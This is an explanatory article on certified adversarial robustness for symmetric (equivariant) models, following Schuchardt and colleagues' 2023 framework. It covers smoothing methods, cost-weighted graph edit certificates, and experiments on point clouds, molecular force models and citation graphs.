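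Schuchardt and colleagues list local gauge symmetries and the symmetries of quantum wave functions among the cases their framework doesn't cover. In a local gauge symmetry, the transformation can vary from place to place, as when someone chooses a separate set of axes at each point of a curved surface. Image rotations are also hard to fit into the framework, for a more practical reason. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees is an exact group action because it only rearranges the pixels, but most other angles introduce the interpolation error that Fischer and colleagues had to bound.

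Molecular models can also lose exact symmetry, even though they don't have a pixel grid. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) attributes small rotation-dependent errors to limited numerical precision and to approximations such as how a program selects neighboring atoms. Definition 1 doesn't require exact equivariance, so it can accommodate these errors by counting them toward δ.

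### Definitions that use true labels

Other researchers have addressed the same weakness of ordinary robustness by including the correct label in the definition, so that a prediction may change when the correct label does. But the correct label of a perturbed input is usually unknown. According to Schuchardt and colleagues, experiments with such definitions have had to use either human participants, as Tramèr and colleagues (2020) did, or simple artificial data whose labels follow a known rule, as Gosch and colleagues (2023) did.

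Symmetry provides part of this information without labeled data. For example, we can know that the forces on a molecule rotate with it without knowing what those forces are. Schuchardt and colleagues compare this to work on neural networks that solve combinatorial problems, in which Geisler and colleagues (2022) used perturbations with a known effect on the correct answer.

For every other perturbation, Definition 1 keeps the ordinary assumption that a small change to the input should barely affect the answer. This assumption can be false. In the three-node graph, deleting the only edge changes the correct label of two nodes from "connected" to "isolated". With a budget of one edit and δ = 0, even a perfect model would fail Definition 1, though it would pass a definition based on true labels. Definition 1 is easier to apply because it doesn't need those labels, but the user has to choose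 a budget small enough that edits within it hardly change the correct answer.

### Use in later research

Several later papers on classification still define robustness as a constant prediction. In their study of equivariant image networks, Wang and colleagues require that the label not change under any perturbation up to a given length. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) cite the 2023 paper in *AdaptDel* and certify that a text classifier's label stays the same when a limited number of tokens (words or word fragments) are inserted, deleted or substituted. A constant label suits this task, because a topic such as "politics" or "sports" has no parts that would need to move when someone inserts a word.

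*Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* (2024) measures the distance between input graphs in the same form as the action-induced distance. It matches the nodes of two graphs as closely as possible, then compares their edges and node features. An attack succeeds if it finds a graph within a set distance of the original that has a different predicted class. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change the class of the whole graph, so the predictions can be compared without first undoing a transformation.

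## How the 2023 paper proves robustness for point clouds, molecules and graphs

Definition 1 covers every small perturbation followed by every transformation in G, and checking them all directly is usually impossible. For graphs, even deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below some ε is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the graphs grow. Some earlier work on graph classifiers avoids such problems with soft matching, in which one node can correspond partly to several others. This allows more perturbations than the original problem, so the guarantee is weaker. Schuchardt and colleagues avoid the search over transformations by choosing a model with the right symmetry.

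### When ordinary robustness is enough

Suppose the model f is equivariant under the same group G as the task. According to Proposition 2, a prediction then satisfies Definition 1 exactly when it is robust in the ordinary sense, with the same distances, budget and tolerance. The proof takes one line:

g⁻¹·f(g·X') = g⁻¹·g·f(X') = f(X').

The transformation cancels, so the error is the same for every g, and the maximum over G makes no difference.

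Researchers had already certified graph networks as robust to a limited number of edge changes. Because these networks are equivariant under renumbering, the same certificates hold for the graph edit distance, so they cover more graphs than originally described. If a graph has ten nodes, each perturbed version has up to 10! = 3,628,800 numberings, and the certificate covers all of them. This guarantee doesn't require computing an edit distance. The hard matching problem has to be solved only to check whether a particular graph lies inside the certified region.

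For invariant classifiers, the orbit-based certificate covers this enlarged region. Proposition 2 extends the idea to predictions that transform with the input, such as forces or lists of node labels.

### Smoothing without losing the symmetry

This approach still requires an ordinary certificate. In 2023, specialized methods for point clouds worked only for PointNet, and none existed for models with continuous symmetries such as rotation. Randomized smoothing works for any architecture, but Proposition 2 requires the smoothed model f to be equivariant, and f may not be equivariant even if the base model h is.

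Smoothing has three steps: adding noise, applying the base model h, and summarizing h's outputs in a single prediction. Proposition 3 states that the smoothed model f is equivariant if every step is. For the noise, this means that adding noise to g·X gives the same distribution as adding noise to X and then transforming the result by g. For the summary rule, it means that transforming all the outputs by g also transforms the summary by g. The proof moves g through the steps one at a time. The 2022 result on Gaussian noise and invariant classifiers is a special case, with a majority vote as the summary rule.

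| Summary rule | Prediction | Output symmetries it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label, chosen separately for each node or point | Permutations, and invariance under any group |
| Mean | The average output | Permutations, rotations, translations and all other affine transformations |
| Elementwise median | The middle value of each coordinate | Permutations, and scaling or shifting of individual coordinates |
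| Center smoothing | The center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs | Every transformation that preserves the output distance |

The elementwise median does not preserve rotation equivariance. For example, if h returns the outputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their median is (0, 0), which stays the same when rotated. But if we first rotate the outputs by 45 degrees, they become (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their median is (0, 0.71). A force model smoothed in this way could predict forces that don't rotate with the molecule, even if h were equivariant.

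The mean doesn't have this problem, but its certificate requires known limits on h's outputs, and a predicted force has no obvious maximum. Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, needs no such limits. In practice, it selects the output with the smallest median distance to the others. In the example, this is (0, 0) both before and after the rotation, because a rotation doesn't change the distances between outputs.

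To certify a numerical prediction, one turns it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a coordinate is below some threshold. Each question defines a classifier, so the bounds from ordinary smoothing apply. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length 0.5σ, if 69% of the outputs around X lie below a threshold, then at least half of those around X' do too. The median at X' therefore lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs around X. Center smoothing applies the same argument to the distance between each output and f(X).

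The right noise depends on the data and on how distance is measured. Gaussian noise suits coordinates under Euclidean distance and preserves rotational symmetry and the other symmetries from the 2022 result. Uniform noise gives guarantees for other distances, such as the sum of the absolute changes, but doesn't preserve rotational symmetry. In the plane, it fills a square, which covers a different region when rotated by 45 degrees. Uniform noise still suits tasks with only permutation and translation symmetry.

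For graphs, the noise must insert and delete edges. Cora-ML, a standard dataset of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, has a table of edges with about 7.3 million entries, of which only 0.14% are ones. Flipping 1% of all entries would add about 73,000 false edges to some 10,000 real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore designed "sparsity-aware" noise in 2020, with separate probabilities for insertion and deletion. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this noise preserves equivariance under renumbering of the nodes. Their experiments used probabilities of 0.1% for insertion and 80% for deletion, which still leaves a noisy copy of Cora-ML with about 7,300 false edges and 2,100 real ones.

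### Graph certificates with separate costs

For some graph architectures, white-box methods give certificates without random sampling. Earlier versions either gave an edit a cost of 1 or ruled it out with an infinite cost. Schuchardt and colleagues allow any cost for each kind of edit:

d_in = c_X⁺ · (attributes inserted) + c_X⁻ · (attributes deleted) + c_A⁺ · (edges inserted) + c_A⁻ · (edges deleted).

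An attribute is a yes-or-no property of a node, such as whether a paper contains a certain word. If each insertion counts as 4 and each deletion as 1, a budget of 25 allows 25 deletions, or six insertions and one deletion. The formula does not cover adding or removing nodes.

A certificate must account for the most harmful edits that fit the budget. Finding them is a knapsack problem, which means choosing items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here an edit's value is how much it can change a number inside the network, and its weight is how much of the budget it uses. Each node can also have its own budget.

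With only two different costs, an exact solution is practical. The best three insertions at a node, for example, are the three with the highest values. A program can therefore list the best result for each allowed number of insertions and deletions at every node, then combine the nodes one by one, tracking the total cost. A faster method ranks edits by value per unit of cost and allows fractions of an edit.

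Suppose the budget is 4, an insertion uses 3 units of it and a deletion uses 1. The possible insertions have values 6 and 5, and the possible deletions have values 1.5 and 1. The worst combination within the budget is the insertion worth 6 and the deletion worth 1.5, for a total of 7.5. The faster method instead uses the last unit on a third of the other insertion and gets 7.67. This method never underestimates the damage, so a certificate that uses it is still valid, although it may miss some robust predictions.

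The simplest of the white-box methods, interval bound propagation, uses these totals to set an upper and a lower limit on each value in the network's first layer. It passes the limits through the remaining layers and certifies the prediction if the lower limit on the predicted label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score. A stronger method, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, replaces the set of reachable outputs with a larger convex set that is easier to search. Schuchardt and colleagues adapted both methods, three other white-box methods and sparsity-aware smoothing to the new costs. Smoothing requires checking every combination of insertions and deletions whose total cost fits the budget.

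### Point clouds

The point cloud experiments used the ModelNet40 shapes again, but with versions of PointNet and DGCNN that ignore only the order of the points, so the relevant distance is the Euclidean distance after pairing the points to make it as small as possible. With σ = 0.2, both smoothed models classified more than 80% of the clouds correctly, and DGCNN had significantly higher certified accuracy. With σ = 0.05, accuracy was 88% for PointNet and 90.4% for DGCNN. It fell to 75.5% and 79.9% at σ = 0.25, where the largest certified distance was about 0.8.

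For comparison, Schuchardt and colleagues cite a white-box method for PointNet that Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *3DVerifier*. It certifies an average distance of 0.959 over 100 test clouds for a nine-layer PointNet with 80.2% accuracy, though the smallest certified distance was 0.006. Because PointNet ignores the order of the points, Proposition 2 turns these results into guarantees for the distance after pairing. The average is not directly comparable to the 0.8, which is the largest distance that can be certified with 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25.

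The average also depends heavily on the network. Mu and colleagues report an average of only 0.039 for a five-layer PointNet without the component that aligns the cloud before classification. The earlier verifier from *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) could not handle the alignment component. Neither method works for DGCNN, but smoothing does.

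### Molecular forces

Predicted forces let chemists simulate how a molecule moves, and errors in one simulation step carry over into the next. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore present their force experiment mainly as a test of robustness to measurement and simulation errors. They trained DimeNet++, an equivariant network, on each of the eight molecules in the MD17 collection, with 1,000 configurations per molecule. Average test errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. They then used center smoothing with Gaussian noise (σ = 1 femtometre) to certify 1,000 further configurations of each molecule.

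For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average bound on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the average test error. But 2 femtometres is only about one fifty-thousandth of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond. This limit also applies to all atoms together, since the distance is calculated over all their coordinates.

In tests with noise levels of σ = 10 and σ = 100 femtometres, the largest certifiable perturbation and the bound on the forces both grew roughly in proportion to σ. If both grew exactly in proportion, certifying a shift of 0.002 ångströms would give bounds about 8 to 50 times the test error. The experiment shows that smoothing can certify an equivariant force model, but not that the resulting guarantee is strong enough for a simulation. Certification was also slow. Each configuration required 30,000 model runs, and certifying one model on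 1,000 configurations took about ten and a half hours.

Results for two other networks show that a more accurate model can have weaker robustness guarantees. SphereNet had test errors of 0.45 to 1.4 kcal/mol/Å, against 0.51 to 1.89 for SchNet. But for perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, SphereNet's average bounds ranged from 0.35 to 1.61, while SchNet's ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. SphereNet's bounds also varied much more between training runs. Both models respect the same symmetries, so equivariance doesn't explain the difference. Schuchardt and colleagues don't investigate its cause.

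### Insertions and deletions in graphs

The graph experiments measured how the cost of each kind of edit affects certified accuracy. Here, a certified prediction is a correct node label that also stays with its node when the nodes are renumbered. One test on Citeseer, a citation network, used an adapted version of Zügner and Günnemann's method to certify a two-layer graph convolutional network, which updates each node using its neighbors. With a budget of 25 and insertion and deletion costs both set to 1, certified accuracy for attribute changes was 6.6%. Raising the insertion cost to 4 increased it to 23.4%, while raising the deletion cost had no noticeable effect.

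A higher insertion cost reduces the number of insertions that fit the budget from 25 to six, so the certificate has fewer perturbations to cover, but the network itself did not become more robust. The contrast with deletions is the useful finding because it suggests that inserted attributes cause most of the harm. Smoothing gave the same pattern for edges on Cora-ML, which agrees with earlier attack experiments in which insertions were more effective than deletions.

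A loose certificate can hide this difference. On Cora-ML, interval bound propagation could certify an edit distance of at most 10, compared with more than 50 for Zügner and Günnemann's method. Changing either cost alone had no visible effect on the results from interval bound propagation.

Deletions mattered more on PROTEINS, a dataset where the model assigns one label to each whole graph. With an insertion cost of 1 and a deletion cost of 4, certified accuracy was 61.2%, against 55.6% with the costs swapped. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest as possible reasons that the task is different, that the network combines information from the entire graph, and that the graphs are much smaller and denser than citation networks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

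### What symmetry does not protect against

An equivariant model can still be easy to attack. Any ordinary attack also counts under Definition 1, because the adversary can choose to apply no transformation. Schuchardt and colleagues attacked an unsmoothed PointNet with a single gradient step, and a graph convolutional network with a method derived from its certificate. Both attacks succeeded often enough for them to conclude that equivariant models need further work on robustness.

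Proposition 2 also requires exact equivariance. Definition 1 applies to any model, but an ordinary certificate does not prove that a model satisfies it if the model lacks the task's symmetry. Proposition 2 therefore excludes vision transformers, which are not equivariant but sometimes outperform equivariant models, and networks that lose their symmetry when a program interpolates a rotated image.

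The triangle inequality partly solves the problem for a nearly equivariant model. Suppose that, for any input within the budget, transforming the input and then undoing the transformation on the prediction changes the prediction by at most η. If an ordinary certificate limits the effect of the perturbation to δ, the total error is at most δ + η. But it is hard to prove a value of η that holds for every transformation and every perturbed input.

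### Later certificates

Most of the later progress has been on graphs. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) certifies predictions when an attacker adds new nodes, which the 2023 cost formula does not allow. Earlier certificates for this attack examined each node separately, so they allowed the attacker a different worst-case attack for every node, although a real attacker has to choose one set of changes for the whole graph. Certifying many nodes together under this restriction raised the share of certified nodes on Citeseer from 0% to 81.2% when the injected nodes amounted to 5% of the graph. The calculation took less than a minute.

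*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) also offers certificates for single nodes and for a whole graph. When its method can't prove a prediction robust, it searches for a perturbation that changes the label.

*AGNNCert* (2025) describes deterministic certificates against any combination of changes to edges, nodes and node attributes. They cover perturbations of size up to 200 for node classification and up to 25 for graph classification. The method divides a graph into subgraphs, classifies each one and takes a vote, so a limited number of edits can change only a limited number of votes.

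These numbers are larger than those in the 2023 experiments, but they do not automatically apply to the graph edit distance. If the division into subgraphs depends on how the nodes are numbered, renumbering them can change the subgraphs and the vote. The voting model is then not equivariant, even if the network that classifies each subgraph is, so Proposition 2 does not apply.

Definition 1 covers only changes to the input of a trained model. Other work certifies against poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports certificates for perturbations up to size 25 for node labels and 30 for graph labels. Its method reduced the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML from 73% to 68%. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) considers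 attackers who change training labels, and finds that using the graph's structure improves worst-case robustness.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) combines the two threats by adding the number of changed labels to the number of inserted and deleted edges. Every edit counts as 1, so this distance cannot distinguish insertions from deletions, as the 2023 costs were meant to.

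*Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) proposes falsifiable safety certificates for force models. For images, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the use of equivariant networks in adversarial defense was still "largely untapped".
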